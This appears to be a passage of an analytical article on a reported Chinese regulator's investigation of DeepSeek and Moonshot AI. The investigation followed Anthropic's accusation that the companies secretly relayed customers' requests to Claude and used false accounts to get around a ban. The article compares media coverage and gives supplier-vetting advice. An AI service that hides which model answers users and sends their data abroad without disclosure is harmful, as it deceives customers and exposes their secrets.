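The most practical advice published so far is for companies in Taiwan. 林 recommends asking an AI supplier which companies actually process a request, when the service switches to another model, where it stores data and whether it trains on that data. A business can check the service documents first, then ask the supplier's sales staff about anything left unanswered. 林 also suggests testing the service with samples that contain no personal details or trade secrets, and having someone responsible for information security confirm how requests are forwarded before the company adopts it.

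These questions help only if the supplier answers honestly, because a customer would struggle to prove by comparing answers that one came from Claude. 林 says confirming the source of an online answer takes knowledge of how the service is built and records of how it processed the request, which customers normally lack.

Customers with enough computing power can avoid the problem by downloading Kimi's published weights and running the model on their own servers. Moonshot then never receives their requests and so cannot relay them. These customers also see how well Kimi performs without any possible help from Claude. Few small businesses could afford to run a model as large as K3. Hiring another company to host it is cheaper, but the customer then has to trust that company with its data.

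People who have typed live passwords or keys into Kimi, or into a coding tool connected to DeepSeek, can replace them without waiting for the CAC or either company to confirm a leak. Source code and surveillance footage are harder to deal with because the CAC has no practical way to make Anthropic delete its copies.

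## How international media read Beijing's decision

News of the investigation spread in several languages within a day. Stan's article for The Next Web appeared on the evening of 22 September, and Sputnik's Chinese service followed about seven and a half hours later. By the next evening, outlets in Ukraine, Russia, Israel and France had also covered the story. A few tried to explain why Beijing would act on an American company's accusation less than two weeks after rejecting the American government's complaints about the same Chinese companies.

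### One source, many retellings

Only The Information is known to have had its own sources on the investigation. Stan credits The Information in its headline. In Ukraine, 24 Канал's *Китай перевіряє DeepSeek та Moonshot AI через перенаправлення запитів до Claude* (2026) cites the American site Gizmodo, which had summarised The Information's report. Sputnik credits only "Western technology media" and begins its headline with "Media" to attribute the story to others.

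Two shorter items added little. The Russian business daily Vedomosti published *Китай начал проверку DeepSeek и Moonshoy после обвинений Anthropic* (2026), misspelling Moonshot in the headline, and the Ukrainian financial site Finance.ua published *DeepSeek і Moonshot AI потрапили під розслідування в Китаї*.

| Outlet | Source for the investigation | How it described the matter |
|---|---|---|
| The Information | unnamed people | "potential data leaks" to Anthropic |
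| The Next Web (Stan) | The Information and Yang's post | user data that "may have reached" Anthropic |
| Sputnik, Chinese service | "Western technology media" | officials assessing how serious a leak was |
| 24 Канал | Gizmodo, citing The Information | a scandal over the "robbery" of Claude |
| Vedomosti | no separate source known | a check following Anthropic's accusations |
| ynet | no separate source known | AI giants suspected of passing information to Anthropic and the United States |
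| Clubic (Rahmoune) | no separate source known | possible leaks abroad, as China tightens control |
| Finance.ua | no separate source known | a check prompted by suspicions |

Readers can't infer the procedure from the differences in wording, because the CAC published no notice and these writers had no official Chinese term to translate. Vedomosti used *proverka*, a check or inspection, which sounds milder than *rassledovanie*, an investigation. 24 Канал used the Ukrainian equivalents of both words in different versions of its headline.

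The word "robbery" in one version of 24 Канал's headline is more misleading, because it implies that Anthropic was the victim. Anyone who read only that headline would think China was acting against theft from an American company, but the article describes a regulator worried about Chinese data.

ynet explains the substance best, because it separates the companies' quarrel over distillation from the privacy questions that relaying raises. It generally presents the relaying as Anthropic's claim, but one of its subheadings states flatly that users did not know Claude was answering them, which is more than Anthropic could establish about Moonshot's customers.

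Some of these outlets did their own work on the accusation. Stan, for instance, added up the totals in Anthropic's report. But none of them is known to have found a second source on the investigation.

Confirmation would have to come from another newsroom with its own sources, and Reuters, Bloomberg, the Financial Times and the South China Morning Post are not known to have published any. Bloomberg had covered both the American advisory and Anthropic's report, and Reuters was still covering distillation in November, so both were following the wider dispute. Their apparent silence is only slight evidence against the story, because few people would know about an unannounced Chinese investigation and most of them would have good reason not to talk.

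### The mainland press

Mainland readers could learn about Anthropic's accusation from their own press. Caixin reported it on 12 September, describing it as a further attack by a company that had repeatedly accused Chinese developers of distillation. Caixin had already run a cover story on the "anti-distillation" war in June, a special report on Kimi's success on 5 September, and a report on the American advisory on 9 September.

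No mainland report of the investigation itself has come to light, from Caixin or anyone else.

The mainland press may have stayed silent because the CAC also licenses online news services in China. An editor who published the story would have been reporting on the publication's own regulator without an official notice to rely on. Mainland journalists may also have tried and failed to confirm the story. Either reason would be enough to explain the silence, so it is poor evidence that the investigation did not happen. In the Didi case, by contrast, the CAC announced its review within days, which gave the mainland press an official statement to report.

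So a Kimi customer who relied on mainland news could have read about the accusation and the commerce ministry's denial of the distillation charge without learning that the regulator was questioning Moonshot's staff.

### Whether an investigation implies a leak

None of the outlets in the table says outright that Beijing at least partly believed Anthropic, though that would be a natural conclusion from the news. Dellinger comes closest, suggesting in Gizmodo that the CAC may share Anthropic's view that relaying probably broke privacy law. Sputnik also writes as if a leak had occurred.

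The CAC had good reason to investigate, regardless of whether Anthropic was right. The American company had just published a description of surveillance data from cameras outside Chinese military sites. Officials needed to check the account before dismissing it and, if it was true, to find out what else had left the country and stop further transfers.

The opening of an investigation adds little evidence that the accusation is true, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a reader thought before the news that there was a 70% chance Moonshot had relayed requests as Anthropic described. Suppose also that the CAC would investigate such a public accusation 95% of the time if it was true and 80% of the time if it was false. The news then multiplies the odds by 95/80, or about 1.19, and raises the reader's estimate from 70% to about 73%. The size of the increase depends on the numbers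 chosen, but it is always small when the regulator would probably investigate either way.

The reported office visits are somewhat better evidence. Officials went to DeepSeek and Moonshot after summoning all seven companies, so whatever the two had told them by then had not ended the inquiry. But Yang attributes the focus on these two companies to the examples in Anthropic's report. If that is right, the CAC may have been following up the most alarming passages of a public report, and may have known little more than any other reader.

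ynet describes officials as investigating how the information reached Claude, which assumes that it did. Anthropic's evidence is strongest on that point, because the company had the requests in its own records. Officials could accept this part of the accusation and still doubt that Moonshot sent the Chinese material, because an engineer can also reach Claude through one of the grey market's transfer stations without Moonshot's involvement. Moonshot's own logs should show which explanation is right.

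The CNKI case is another reason for caution, because it began with worries about defence research and ended in a fine over personal information. In the relaying case, even the initial worry is known only from second-hand accounts.

The investigation shows that the CAC took the accusation seriously. Chinese officials had called the American charges of distillation groundless, and the CAC could have dismissed Anthropic's report in the same way.

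### Guarding data while defending distillation

According to 24 Канал, the regulator worried more about leaks abroad than about distillation, which could reconcile the investigation with those denials. ynet's distinction between the two practices suggests the same.

Sputnik's five-paragraph article reports the two Chinese positions without comment. One paragraph describes the government's fear that data had been exposed, and the last gives the foreign ministry's answer to American accusations. Spokesperson Mao Ning said that China and the United States are both major AI powers and should cooperate more. She spoke on 9 September, the day before Anthropic published its report, so she cannot have been answering the relaying charge. Sputnik gives the date, but a hurried reader could easily mistake her remarks for Beijing's response to the leak.

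This explanation fits the known facts better than any other in the coverage. The two positions are consistent because any wrong done by distillation is to Anthropic, whereas relaying exposes Chinese customers and institutions. Different bodies also handle the two issues, with the commerce and foreign ministries answering foreign governments and the CAC policing data that leaves the country. The CAC's reported focus on DeepSeek and Moonshot also fits a search for leaked data, because Anthropic's examples of exposed Chinese secrets came from those two companies and not from Alibaba, whose distillation campaign was much larger.

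The two matters would be harder to keep apart if the CAC found against either company. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot saved some relayed exchanges for training, so the same request could be evidence of both practices. A published finding that Moonshot had forwarded customers' questions to Claude would also be an official Chinese admission that Moonshot had used a model it was barred from. American officials would surely quote it to support the distillation charge.

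The CAC could avoid much of that embarrassment by referring to an unnamed "overseas recipient" in its decision and leaving out what Moonshot did with the answers. It could also keep the decision private.

### Control over foreign ties

Clubic's summary of Rahmoune's article presents the investigation as an example of how China "too" is tightening control over its AI companies' links with other countries. The "too" presumably refers to American restrictions, though the summary does not state the comparison.

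The trend toward tighter state control of Chinese AI seems real. Before Anthropic's September report, Beijing was already considering tighter control over the technology, and regulators had made Moonshot dismantle its overseas corporate structure.

Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China's investigation into AI application* (2026) classifies the CAC's spring campaign on AI applications as content moderation and gives the concern behind it as "information integrity". Moonshot isn't among the companies it names. The campaign shows that the regulator was paying close attention to AI companies at home, but it provides little evidence about their foreign connections.

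The link to Anthropic was also an unusual foreign tie, because Moonshot and DeepSeek had no partnership with the company that Beijing could regulate. They allegedly used false accounts to get around a ban, and Anthropic itself was trying to cut them off. If Beijing had mainly wanted to end Chinese companies' dependence on Claude, Alibaba would have been a more obvious target than DeepSeek.

Rahmoune's account describes the investigation's effect better than its motive. Any inquiry into data sent abroad gives the state more say over how companies deal with foreigners, whatever prompted it. The audits Rahmoune reports at other AI companies are a sign of this, because they suggest that companies not known to be under CAC investigation had begun checking their own practices. A general order to stop using foreign models would be much stronger evidence of the motive, but no such order is known.

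### The summit and the dialogue on AI

The investigation became public shortly before Donald Trump was due to host Xi Jinping in Washington. The American advisory of 8 September had come only weeks before the planned meeting, according to *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models*, a Bloomberg article republished by Deccan Chronicle. Bloomberg expected the advisory to increase friction between the two countries.

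AI was already part of their diplomacy, since the two presidents had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on it.

The Information tagged its article on the investigation with both presidents' names and the term "u.s.-china ai dialogue", so its editors evidently thought the diplomacy was relevant. The tags do not show that any source described the investigation as a move in the talks.

24 Канал expected AI regulation to be one of the main subjects of the presidents' meeting, and suggested that the investigation "may serve as a kind of goodwill gesture" by showing that China was ready to control its technology companies and respect international norms. No other outlet is known to have made this argument.

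The timing gives this reading little support. Anthropic chose the date of its report, and the CAC could hardly have responded to the examples in it before 10 September. Any prompt response would have come just before the summit, which was only weeks away. The timing would also suit a hostile purpose, since Chinese negotiators could have used the leak to complain about American AI companies holding Chinese military data.

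A goodwill gesture also works only if the other side knows about it, and the CAC announced nothing. Chinese officials may have told their American counterparts privately, or someone in Beijing may have wanted The Information to have the story. Both are possible because Yang and Liu's sources are unnamed, but nobody has reported evidence of either.

The largest difficulty with reading the investigation as a concession to Washington is that it offered almost nothing Washington had asked for. American officials wanted China to stop its companies from extracting the abilities of American models. The CAC was reportedly trying to find out whether Chinese secrets had reached an American company, under Chinese law and in China's own interest. Stopping the relaying would reduce unauthorised requests to Claude, but by Anthropic's figures relaying made up little of Moonshot's traffic and none of Alibaba's.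 Action against Alibaba would have been a far more convincing concession.

An investigation that left distillation alone would fit the position Chinese regulators took at the July meetings in Chengdu, so it is hard to see it as a new offer to Washington.

The summit could more plausibly have affected how openly the CAC proceeded. Announcing in September that military data might have reached an American company would have embarrassed Beijing just before Xi's visit. But the visit cannot fully explain the lack of a CAC announcement about the case, because none was known by early December either.
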